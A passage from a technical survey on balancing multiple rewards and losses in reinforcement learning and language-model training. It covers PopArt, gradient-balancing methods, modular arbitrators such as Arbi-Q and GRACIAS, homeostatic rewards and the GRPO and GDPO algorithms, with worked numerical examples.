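PopArt, applied to each head separately, did almost as well as return-based scaling on some measures but had a much lower median score. In *Asterix*, the score counter resets at a million points, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. PopArt's recent statistics jumped at each reset, and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed. Return-based scaling uses statistics from all past experience, so its scale barely moved.

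Schaul and colleagues advise against dividing by the agent's current errors, because these shrink as a head becomes accurate and the division then magnifies the remaining noise. In a shared network, the noise from an easy head would disturb the other heads.

### Five balancing methods

Outside reinforcement learning, researchers have developed many ways to balance the losses of a network that performs several tasks. The methods below differ in what they are meant to equalize.

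**Uncertainty weighting.** Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, trained one network to label the objects in street scenes and estimate their distance. The best weights depended on whether distances were in meters or millimeters. Their method learns a noise level σᵢ for each task along with the network, by minimizing

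$$\sum_i \left(\frac{L_i}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i\right)$$

where Lᵢ is the task's loss. For a fixed loss, the minimum is at σᵢ² = Lᵢ, so each weighted loss tends toward the same value, one half. This can overcorrect early in training. In the food and wolf example, the wolf head's first gradient is about 100 times larger, but its squared error is about 10,000 times larger. If the noise levels adjusted at once, the wolf head's weighted gradient would be only a hundredth of the food head's.

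**GradNorm.** Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues' method instead adjusts the loss weights λᵢ until the weighted gradients reach target lengths:

$$\|\lambda_i\, g_i\| \;\to\; \bar{G}\; r_i^{\,\alpha}$$

Here gᵢ is the gradient of task i's loss, Ḡ is the average length of the weighted gradients, and rᵢ is the fraction of the task's initial loss that remains, divided by the average fraction across tasks. With α = 0, all the weighted gradients have the same target length. With a larger α, tasks that are learning slowly get longer targets. If 20% of the food loss and 60% of the wolf loss remain, then r is 0.5 for food and 1.5 for the wolf, and α = 1.5 makes the wolf's target gradient about five times as long as food's. This rule suits losses that fall steadily. In reinforcement learning, a head's loss can rise when the agent discovers new rewards, which would look like slow learning.

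**MGDA.** The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted to deep networks, looks for a step that improves every task. It finds the weighted average of the gradients with the shortest length:

$$\min_{\lambda}\Big\|\sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i\Big\|^2 \quad\text{with } \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

A small step along the shortest average reduces every loss, unless that average is zero, in which case no step can do so and the algorithm stops.

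**PCGrad.** Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, say that two gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. They argue that conflict is harmful mainly when one gradient is also much longer and the loss surface curves sharply, because a step can then help the dominant task less, and hurt the other more, than the gradients predict. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other, and then adds the results:

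$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j$$

**Nash-MTL.** This method applies the Nash product to the tasks' improvements. Its step d is a weighted sum of the gradients in which each weight is 1 divided by that task's own improvement:

$$d = \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{1}{g_i \cdot d}$$

As with the Nash product, rescaling a task's loss doesn't change the result.

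### One conflict in numbers

Suppose the shared body has two parameters. The step that reduces the food head's loss fastest is (1, 0). For the wolf head it is (−6, 8), which is ten times as long. The two steps conflict because their dot product is negative (−6). The table shows the step each method takes and how quickly it reduces each loss. A negative rate means the loss rises. For GradNorm, α = 0 and the weights have settled and add up to 2. Uncertainty weighting also depends on the losses, which are 1 for food and 100 for the wolf.

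| Method | Step | Food gain | Wolf gain | What it equalizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−5, 8) | −5 | 94 | Nothing |
| Uncertainty weighting | (0.47, 0.04) | 0.47 | −2.5 | Weighted losses |
| GradNorm | (0.73, 1.45) | 0.73 | 7.3 | Gradient lengths |
| MGDA | (0.57, 0.50) | 0.57 | 0.57 | Gains in original units |
| PCGrad | (0.64, 8.48) | 0.64 | 64 | Nothing, but removes the conflict |
| Nash-MTL | (0.63, 1.26) | 0.63 | 6.3 | Proportional gains |

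The plain sum makes the food head worse, and uncertainty weighting makes the wolf head worse. GradNorm and Nash-MTL both step in the direction halfway between the two gradients here, though they can differ with more than two heads.

The methods also respond differently to scale. If the wolf gradient becomes another ten times longer, GradNorm and Nash-MTL keep their direction. PCGrad's step becomes (0.64, 80.48), so the wolf head dominates even more. MGDA still gives both heads equal gains in the new units, so the wolf head improves about nine times more slowly than before. Sener and Koltun's implementation therefore rescales the gradients before applying MGDA.

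### The case for fixed weights

Two 2022 papers argued that balancing methods were no better than a simple weighted sum of the losses. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues trained networks to translate English into both French and Chinese. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as varying fixed loss weights, and plotted the best trade-offs between the two languages. MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad and two other methods all fell on the same curve. In most runs, the balancing methods barely changed their weights during training.

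Each method reached a different trade-off between the two languages, so choosing a method partly meant choosing which language to prioritize. MGDA beat GradNorm and PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score but lost to them when the languages counted equally. A well-chosen fixed weighting beat all of these methods in both cases. MGDA also cut training speed from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second. Using that computation for a network four times as deep improved results in both languages.

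Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, simply added up the task losses, with every weight set to 1. With ordinary protections against overfitting, this plain sum matched the balancing methods on three image benchmarks. On Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, none of the methods significantly beat the plain sum on 10 or 50 tasks. A run on 50 tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

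Kurin and colleagues' results are weaker evidence against balancing than they seem, because they normalized the rewards before training. Yu and colleagues had reported a gain of more than 30 percentage points for PCGrad, but Kurin and colleagues suspect that the plain sum did poorly in that comparison because the rewards were not normalized. They also suggest that PCGrad helps partly by evening out the tasks' reward scales, which PopArt could do with less computation. If so, differences in reward scale do cause problems, but a designer can fix them before any gradients conflict.

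The main objection to fixed weights is that finding them takes many training runs. *AutoScale* (2025) acknowledges that they do as well as the specialized methods in practice, and proposes a way to find them in a single run. The search may be easier than it looks, since *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that the best weights were fairly consistent across networks of different depths and widths. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) trained new networks with fixed weights taken from runs of three balancing methods, including Nash-MTL. The results were competitive, though sometimes less stable. In the original runs, the weights had settled at constant values late in training.

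Balancing methods are still in use where rewards differ greatly in kind. *MARBLE* (2026) trains diffusion models, which mostly generate images, on several rewards at once. In 80% of the batches measured, the weighted-sum update worked against the worst-served reward. *MARBLE* scales the gradients to a common length and combines them much as MGDA does, and its update never worked against that reward. The 80% figure shows that the rewards conflict, but, like the canceled advantages that Ambadkar and colleagues measured, it does not necessarily mean that the weighted-sum update was wrong.

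Conflicts may also be milder in reinforcement learning than research on supervised learning suggests. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) found that tasks interfered with each other much more when language models learned from example answers than when they were trained with reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning comparing each answer with others from the same model, which cancels much of what the answers' gradients have in common.

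### Meta-World and larger value networks

Much of the dispute in reinforcement learning relies on Meta-World, whose reward functions changed after its release. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) showed that researchers had been comparing results across the two versions. In the old version, the pick-and-place reward ranged from slightly below zero to about 1,200. In the new one, rewards run from 0 to 10, and total returns are more similar across tasks. The table shows success rates, in percent, on the ten-task benchmark for three multi-task network designs.

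| Design | Old rewards | New rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 |

The gap between the best and worst design was 45 points with the old rewards and 11 with the new ones. PCGrad and Soft Modularization were still the two best methods on ten tasks, but their lead on 50 tasks was much smaller with the new rewards. The two sets of rewards also guide the robot differently, so scale may not explain the whole change.

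Network size explains another part of the differences. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) widened an ordinary network until it had as many parameters as the specialized designs, and it matched or beat them. The extra size mattered most in the critic, the part of the agent that estimates values. Performance fell substantially when they shrank the critic but stayed about the same when they shrank the policy network.

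*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* found that gradients conflicted less often as the critic grew. Its agent beat PCGrad without gradient surgery, and the larger critic accounted for about 60% of the improvement over the basic algorithm. The agent still needed a correction for scale, because with squared errors and unnormalized rewards, losses and gradients varied widely in size between tasks. Normalizing returns helped, and combining this with a prediction over bins in place of the squared error helped more.

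### Learning capacity and priority

Weighting a value head's loss is different from weighting its drive. Halving the wolf head's loss weight doesn't change the value at which its error is smallest, so a network with enough capacity and training learns the same wolf values with any positive weight. When the network has too little capacity, the loss weights determine which drive's values are less accurate.

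Schaul and colleagues rescale the errors instead of the rewards so that the values keep their original units, which matters when another part of the agent combines those values. As with PopArt, accurate values can still produce the wrong priorities if the reward scales are badly chosen.

These methods have a different effect on a policy that several drives share, because the gradients then determine the behavior directly. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number, and raising it makes the bunny more likely to go north and less likely to go south. The food drive pushes this number up with a strength of 1, and the wolf drive pushes it down with a strength of 10. If the two gradients are simply added, the number falls until the bunny almost always goes south. MGDA gives the food gradient a weight of 10/11 and the wolf gradient 1/11, so the two cancel and learning stops immediately. PCGrad removes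 both gradients completely, GradNorm with α = 0 makes them equal and opposite, and Nash-MTL finds no step that helps both drives. With any of these four methods, a bunny whose initial policy happens to send it north 90% of the time keeps going north that often.

Kurin and colleagues prove that MGDA can stop at any point where two tasks' gradients are exactly opposite. On Meta-World, opposite gradients are a side effect of sharing a network, since the agent does one task at a time and its input identifies the task. When two drives compete for the same action, opposite gradients reflect a real trade-off that the designer has to decide. An agent with a shared policy can therefore use methods like MGDA on its value heads, but it should train the policy on an explicitly weighted sum of the drives' advantages.

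## Module weights that change with the situation

The explicit weight on each drive is constant, so a module gains influence only when the gaps between its action values grow. Those gaps depend only on the module's own input. The wolf module's input doesn't include the bunny's hunger, and the food module's values are the same after ten meals as after none. A designer can let the weights vary by training an arbitrator that sets them in each state, or by giving each module a reward that shrinks as the bunny satisfies the corresponding need.

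### Arbi-Q learns which module to obey

Simpkins and Isbell's version of the "benevolent dictator" is an arbitrator called Arbi-Q. It is a reinforcement learner whose possible actions are the modules, so its table holds one value for each state and each module. It learns from an overall reward that the designer writes for the agent as a whole. Each time step has four parts:

1. The arbitrator looks up the current state and picks a module, usually the one with the highest value there.
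2. That module picks a move, usually the one it values most, and the agent makes it.
3. The arbitrator receives the overall reward and updates its value for picking that module in that state.
4. Every module updates its own table from the move and its own reward, including the modules that the arbitrator passed over.

The arbitrator never uses the size of a module's values. Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten doesn't change its highest-valued move in any state, so the arbitrator's problem stays the same.

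### Ten times the wolf reward

Simpkins and Isbell compared Arbi-Q with GM-Sarsa, which adds up the values of modules trained by Sarsa. They scored both agents by a separate measure that gave 0 for a step on which the bunny meets the wolf, 1 for a step on which it finds food, and 0.5 for every other step. Arbi-Q's overall reward was identical to this score. The researchers paused learning 100 times during each run and measured the average score per step over 1,000 test episodes.

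GM-Sarsa and Arbi-Q reached similar scores with the usual module rewards. The food module received 1.0 for a meal and −0.1 for a step without one, and the wolf module received −1.0 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for a safe step. Simpkins and Isbell then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written that module. GM-Sarsa settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q did as well as before.

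Adding up the module rewards for each kind of step shows why GM-Sarsa's score fell.

| Step | Sum of module rewards | Sum with wolf rewards × 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No food, no wolf | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Meal | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Wolf attack | −1.1 | −10.1 | 0 |
| Meals that offset one attack | 1 | 10 | 1 |

With the usual rewards, the sum that GM-Sarsa tries to maximize is the score on a different scale. After the change, one attack counted as much as ten meals in the sum but still only as much as one meal in the score. GM-Sarsa's lower score therefore reflects a change in priorities more than a failure to learn. Arbi-Q ignores the second programmer's factor of ten whatever the reason for it. That is correct if the factor was an accident of units, but if the programmer meant that wolves matter ten times as much, the designer has to put that priority back in the overall reward.

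Arbi-Q has two other drawbacks. It always follows one module, so it never picks a compromise action except by exploring. In the earlier example, that action is east, because the food module favors north and the wolf module favors south. Its table can also be large. If the arbitrator must distinguish all 15,625 combinations of positions, it has 31,250 values to learn, half as many as a single learner but six times as many as the two modules together. A coarser description of the state, such as the distance to the wolf, would reduce that number.

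### GRACIAS learns how much weight each module gets

Gupta and colleagues keep the arbitrator but go back to adding values, so that the agent can compromise. Their method, GRACIAS (Global Reward Aware Composition of Individual Action Utilities), works as follows:

1. The arbitrator, a neural network, takes the state and outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for each module.
2. Each module outputs its values for all the actions.
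3. The agent multiplies each module's values by its weight, adds the results and takes the action with the largest total.

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i(s)\, Q_i(s_i, a), \qquad 0 \le w_i(s) \le 1$$

4. The arbitrator learns from the overall reward, treating the list of weights as its action.
5. Each module learns from its own reward and the action the agent took.

Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary summed-value selection, and setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives Arbi-Q. The arbitrator explores by sometimes adding random noise to its weights. Gupta and colleagues show that learning converges, possibly only to a local optimum, if the modules learn much faster than the arbitrator. Each can then be treated as nearly fixed while the other learns.

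The modules use Q-learning, although Russell and Zimdars had shown that it learns the wrong values when the modules' values are summed. Gupta and colleagues chose it because it can reuse stored experience, and they rely on the arbitrator to compensate. A weight can scale down the values of a module that overestimates every action, but it can't correct errors that differ from one action to the next.

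They tested GRACIAS on three tasks: a version of the bunny's world, the Racetrack task from Russell and Zimdars's paper, and the Atari game *Qbert*. They trained five copies of each agent and averaged 15 test runs at each point in training. The table shows how the agents did when a search had tuned the module rewards for summing and when the rewards were badly matched.

| Agent | Tuned reward scales | Mismatched reward scales |
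|---|---|---|
| Summed values | Good in Bunny World and Racetrack, poor in *Qbert* | Poor in all three |
| Arbi-Q | Slow and worse in all three | Slow and worse in all three |
| GRACIAS | Good in all three | Good in all three |
| Single network (Double DQN) | Good but slower | Good but slower |

Gupta and colleagues chose the mismatched scales because summing did poorly on them, so that column shows that summing can fail but not how often it does. In a separate test with five reward scales in Bunny World, the summed agent was unstable and scored lower on many of them, while GRACIAS did well on all five. GRACIAS also learned faster when one of its modules was already trained, but the single network could not use a pretrained module.

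In Bunny World, food rewards much larger than the predator rewards made the summed agent ignore the predator and die quickly. Arbi-Q did badly because the predator follows the bunny almost all the time, so a bunny controlled only by the food module gets caught, and one controlled only by the predator module never eats. Simpkins and Isbell's wolf left more room for the modules to take turns, which probably explains why Arbi-Q matched summing there. Gupta and colleagues point out that Arbi-Q needed orders of magnitude more steps even in that experiment.

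Bunny World is a weak test of weights that change with the state. The predator module gives the same value to all moves that don't lead to immediate death, so any small fixed weight on food is enough to choose correctly among them. *Qbert* provides better evidence. Gupta and colleagues found no fixed scales that worked there, and the summed agent failed even after long training. They attribute this to the modules' importance varying from state to state.

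### The arbitrator's reward is a new exchange rate

With an arbitrator, the modules' reward scales don't have to match, but the designer has to write the overall reward, and its values set the priorities. Simpkins and Isbell's version gives 1 for a meal, 0 for an attack and 0.5 for a step on which nothing happens. With the other two values fixed, the 0.5 determines how much risk of attack the agent should accept for a meal. The table shows the effect of changing only that value.

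| Reward for a safe step | Gain from a meal | Loss from an attack | Meals that offset one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |

At 0.1, the bunny would accept nine attacks for one meal. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write this reward. They suggest thinking of it as the score in a video game, or asking why the agent should eat and avoid wolves at all, which they answer with "to live longer". The overall reward improves on matching scales because it puts all the exchange rates in one place, and adding a module written by someone else doesn't change them. The arbitrator's changing weights don't conflict with Pitis's point that a consistent agent must give its objectives the same weights in every state, because the overall reward defines the agent's preferences and the changing weights are only a way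 of maximizing it.

A designer who has an overall reward could skip the modules and train one network on it. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, that network eventually did about as well as GRACIAS, so the benefit of the modules and arbitrator was faster learning.

Limiting the weights to between 0 and 1 doesn't restrict which balances GRACIAS can express, since only the ratio between weights matters. It does make some of them hard to find. In the earlier example, the summed choice is north when the wolf module's relative scale is below 0.75, east between 0.75 and 5, and south above 5. Suppose the arbitrator begins by drawing both weights at random between 0 and 1:

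| Wolf rewards multiplied by | Tries that go north | Tries that go east | Tries that go south |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 52.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 3.75% | 21.25% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 0.21% | 99.75% |

If the wolf module's rewards are a thousand times too large, the arbitrator would try the compromise about once in 470 attempts. Even after finding it, the arbitrator has to keep the wolf weight between 0.00075 and 0.005 times the food weight, and a small error in the network's output can push it out of that range. Gupta and colleagues' robustness results cover only the scales they tried, and learning must become impractically slow at some scales. Dividing each module's values by a frozen standard deviation before weighting them would avoid this problem, as would having the arbitrator choose the logarithm of each weight.

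Arbi-Q keeps working if a module is rescaled after training, because the module's highest-valued actions stay the same. In GRACIAS, rescaling a module makes the learned weights wrong by the same factor, so the arbitrator has to learn them again.

### Drives that satiate

Animals have no one to write an overall reward for them, but their needs fade as they satisfy them. Homeostasis is the process of keeping an internal level, such as hydration or blood sugar, near a set point. Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns this into a reward: the amount by which an action brings the level closer to its set point. With the level h, the set point h* and a squared distance, the formula is

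$$D_t = (h^* - h_t)^2, \qquad r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

If the bunny is d units short of food, one unit reduces the squared distance by d² − (d − 1)² = 2d − 1. A unit is worth 19 at a deficit of 10, 9 at a deficit of 5 and 1 at a deficit of 1. At the set point, another unit is worth −1, so the bunny stops eating. The module's action gaps grow and shrink with hunger in the same way. Plain summing therefore gives the drive with the largest deficit the most influence, without an arbitrator. This works only if the module's input includes the current food level.

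The rewards for getting hungrier are negative, and this matters. The discounted total of all future rewards can be rearranged into

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\,(D_{t+k} - D_{t+k+1}) = D_t - (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1} D_{t+k}$$

The current distance D_t is already fixed, so the agent does best by minimizing a weighted average of its future distances. It can't gain by starving itself before a bigger meal, because the penalty for getting hungry is at least as large as the reward for eating later. If a designer gave the bunny a reward of 19 for a unit of food at a deficit of 10, but no penalty while the deficit grew, the bunny would have an incentive to skip meals.

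Satiation also limits the damage from a badly chosen scale. Suppose the designer multiplies a thirst module's rewards by ten. If drinking earned a fixed reward, the module could dominate the bunny's choices forever. With homeostatic rewards, a unit of water at a deficit of 2 is worth 10 × 3 = 30, more than a unit of food at a deficit of 10, which is worth 19. Once the water deficit falls to 1, a unit of water is worth only 10, so the bunny goes to eat. If food and water are equally easy to reach, the bunny keeps its water deficit at roughly a tenth of its food deficit.

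The scale problem remains because the levels have units. If an engineer records hydration in units ten times smaller, each hydration deficit becomes ten times larger and its square a hundred times larger. The set points matter as well. Pihlakas's *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* warns that an agent with a badly chosen set point may harm its other objectives while pursuing a target it can't reach.

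### A hidden difference between two homeostatic agents

Dulberg and colleagues compared a single-network agent to an agent with four modules, using homeostatic rewards. The modular agent needed less random exploration, coped better with the frozen level, and reached stable levels sooner. The single network overshot its set points before settling. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, interprets the results as a sign that the modular design is more efficient in complex environments.

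The two agents' rewards differed in a way that bears on the frozen-level test. Each module received the drop in its own squared distance. The single network received the drop in a combined distance, the square root of the sum of the fourth powers:

$$D = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (h_i^* - h_i)^4}$$

When only one level is off its set point, this equals the squared distance, so the two rewards agree. When several levels are off, the largest deviation dominates. Freezing one level at 20, which is 15 above its set point of 5, permanently adds 15⁴ = 50,625 under the square root.

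| Improvement in another level | Module's reward | Single network's reward, before freezing | Single network's reward, after freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit from 4 to 3 | 7 | 7 | 0.39 |
| Deficit from 1 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.002 |

(The before-freezing column assumes that the remaining levels are at their set points.) Dulberg and colleagues correctly note that a frozen level gives no further reward. By the paper's formula, freezing one level also cut the single network's reward for looking after the other three by a factor of 18 to 450. The single network also had to handle an input far outside its experience, so the formula may explain only part of its failure. A fairer test would base its reward on the plain sum of the four squared distances.

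This objection doesn't apply to the exploration result, since no level was frozen at that stage. The 2023 journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, tested agents in a variety of environments and found that modular agents also coped better as the number of needs increased. It attributes this to their built-in exploration and more efficient internal representations. In 2022, Dulberg and colleagues had also suggested adding an arbitrator, another learning agent that reweights the drives as conditions change.

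### Diminishing returns for drives without a set point

Some objectives, such as money, have no natural stopping point. A designer can still keep such a drive from dominating the others by passing its total through a concave function, which rises more and more slowly as the total grows. The logarithm is a common choice.

Suppose an agent can collect either 10 gold coins or 4 gold and 4 silver ones. The 10 gold coins score higher under a plain sum, by 10 to 8. If we instead add ln(1 + x) for each metal, the mixture scores higher, by 3.22 to 2.40. If each gold coin now counts as 100, the gold alone scores higher under a plain sum, by 1,000 to 404, but the mixture still scores higher with logarithms, by 7.60 to 6.91. This is because, for large totals, multiplying by 100 adds about ln 100 to both options. The Nash product's ranking is also unaffected by scale, because its logarithm is a sum of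 logarithms.

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents a set of grid worlds. In one, the agent can collect gold without limit but is penalized when its food or drink level is too low or too high. In another, it must also balance gold against silver. Pihlakas argues that unlimited gains in gold should never make up for hunger. He proposes treating safety objectives as soft constraints whose weight grows exponentially with the deviation from the objective, so that the agent can trade off a little safety but not much.

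Concave functions make the agent's best choice depend on what it already has. In the earlier choice between a certain 40 points and an even chance of 100 or nothing, an agent with no points does better under ln(1 + x) with the certain 40, by 3.71 to 2.31. With 1,000 points already collected, the gamble is slightly better, by 6.956 to 6.948. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that for this reason, no reward that depends only on the current step can express the standard risk-averse utility functions. The agent has to include its running totals in its state. Homeostatic drives mostly meet this requirement already, because the bunny's hunger summarizes its past meals.

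The starting point also matters. Adding a constant to one module's values doesn't change which action has the highest plain sum, but it can change which has the highest sum of logarithms. If the value of gold is ln(1 + coins), ten more coins add 2.40 for an agent that starts with none and 0.09 for one that starts with 100.

Losses cause the worst scale problem. In a research agenda, Pihlakas favors exponential penalties for losses because a concave function has to fall ever faster as losses grow. Suppose a gain of x counts as ln(1 + x) and a loss of x counts as 1 − eˣ. A loss of 0.3 in one objective then counts as −0.35, and a gain of 0.42 in another offsets it. If someone records the first objective in units ten times smaller, the same loss becomes 3 and counts as −19.1, and offsetting it takes a gain of nearly 200 million in the other objective. Pihlakas warns that exponential penalties,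 carelessly applied, could dominate the homeostatic drives and cause the runaway behavior they were supposed to prevent.

Constraints avoid the need for such steep penalties. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes that an AI system first discard every action that violates a constraint, such as privacy or consent, that applies in the current context, and then compare the remaining actions on preferences such as helpfulness and style. Rescaling the preferences can't bring back a discarded action. The designer still has to decide which constraints apply in each context and what the system should do when every action violates one.

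### Tests on learning agents and language models

There is little evidence that agents learn to respect such rewards. According to Pihlakas's agenda, standard reinforcement learning algorithms did poorly on his grid worlds, and training agents to imitate good behavior has not solved them either.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave similar tasks to two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, without training them on the rewards. At each of 100 steps, the models read the rules, the history and a separate reward for each objective, then replied with the amounts to consume. Each model attempted each task ten times.

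In one task, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two totals that started at 110 and 120. The reward for each was logarithmic, and a penalty applied when the totals drifted apart. By the last step, a model that put everything into the second total would earn 0.9 for the harvest and lose 504 for the imbalance. In another task, the model had to keep one or two levels near a target while random changes pushed them up and down. Each unit consumed earned 1 point, but a level 11 units above its target brought a penalty of 110 points per step.

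The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and completed some runs without trouble. In other runs, they began to maximize one objective and neglect the other, pushed a level far beyond its target, or repeated their own earlier answers. These failures began long before the history filled the context window, and even though the displayed rewards indicated that the models should stop. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that some of the runaway behavior is self-imitation, in which the models continue the pattern of their past actions regardless of the consequences.

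These failures were identified by reading the logs, without an automatic measure, and newer models may do better. The models never trained on the rewards, so the experiment doesn't test whether concave rewards shape what an agent learns. It shows that a well-balanced set of rewards, fully visible and impossible to exploit, was not enough to keep these models' behavior balanced.

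## Combining several rewards when training language models

The language models in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's tests read about their rewards but never trained on them. When developers train language models on rewards, they usually use several at once. The model answers many prompts, the developer's system scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some scores come from programs that check whether an answer is correct, follows a required format and stays under a length limit. Others come from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks, or from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer.

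Most developers add the rewards together and train a single policy on the total. The relative weights of the rewards therefore apply only during training, so a developer who finds the finished model's answers too short has to train it again.

### GRPO and the collapsing totals

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, typically between 4 and 32. GRPO adds up the rewards of each answer j, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

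$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}, \qquad R_j = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,j}$$

Here r is the answer's score on reward k, and w is that reward's weight. If an answer has a positive advantage, training makes each of its tokens (words or parts of words) more likely. Training also clips large changes, as PPO does. The group's mean replaces a value network.

Multiplying all the rewards by the same constant changes nothing, because the constant cancels, but multiplying only one of them changes how much it counts relative to the others, as in any linear scalarization.

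Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in *GDPO* that the division also erases a difference between prompts. Suppose the model writes two answers to each prompt, and each answer can earn one point for correctness and one for format. The table gives the advantage of the better answer. The worse answer gets the same number with a minus sign.

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
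|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

With totals of 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are ±0.5/0.71 = ±0.71. With totals of 0 and 2, the distance from the mean and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages are still ±0.71. Liu and colleagues argue that an answer earning both rewards should produce a stronger signal than one earning a single reward.

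Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,j} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

The method then rescales all the advantages in the batch together, so that they don't grow as the developer adds rewards. With totals of 0 and 2, each reward contributes 0.71, for a sum of 1.41.

GDPO still fails to distinguish some answers that GRPO treats as equal. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which the first two earn only the same one of two rewards and the third earns only the other. Each answer's total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. The two normalized rewards are opposites here, so with equal weights they cancel under GDPO too.

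GDPO ranks answers differently from GRPO when one reward is rarer than the other. Suppose 16 answers to a problem include one correct answer, which is too long, and eight wrong answers that meet the length limit. Under GRPO with equal weights, the correct answer ties with the short wrong ones at a total of 1. Under GDPO, being correct is worth 4.0 and being short is worth 1.9, so the correct answer ranks higher. If eight answers are correct and the only short one is wrong, the values swap, and the short wrong answer ranks above the long correct ones.

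### Tool calls, mathematics and code

In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models to write tool calls, which are requests to other programs such as a search engine. The format reward was 0 or 1. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the names of the tools and their parameters matched a reference. Each model trained for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four answers per prompt. The table shows average percentages over five runs on a public test of tool calling.

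| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3 | 0 |
| | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

GRPO without the division by the standard deviation never learned the format, probably because the division gives every prompt the same total strength. When four answers are equally good except for their format, GRPO with the division trains the format at full strength. Without it, a format difference of 1 produces a much smaller advantage than a correctness difference of up to 6, and prompts with large correctness differences dominate the batch.

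The second experiment used 40,000 competition mathematics problems, 16 answers per problem and 500 steps. An answer earned 1 point for being correct and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on the AIME, a difficult American high-school competition. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by the percentage of answers over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
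|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but every trained model was less accurate than before training. On easier tests, the two methods were closer, and GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate. The rarity effect probably explains part of GDPO's advantage, because it strengthens the signal from a lone correct answer to a hard problem and the signal against a lone overlong answer once nearly all the others are short.

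The third experiment trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 programming problems. With rewards for passing tests and for length, GDPO raised the share of tests passed on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer programs with errors and fewer answers that were too long. On CodeContests, for example, both methods passed 65.6% of tests, while the share of programs with errors fell from 3.9% to 2.5% with GDPO.

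### What happens to the designer's ranges

In the tool-calling task, a perfect call earned six points more than the worst possible call, and correct formatting earned one point. GDPO rescales each reward to remove this difference in range. The table shows the two methods applied to four hypothetical answers.

| Answer | Format | Correctness | Total | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
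| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.48 | −0.79 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.86 | 1.21 |
| D | 1 | −3 | −2 | −1.43 | −0.91 |

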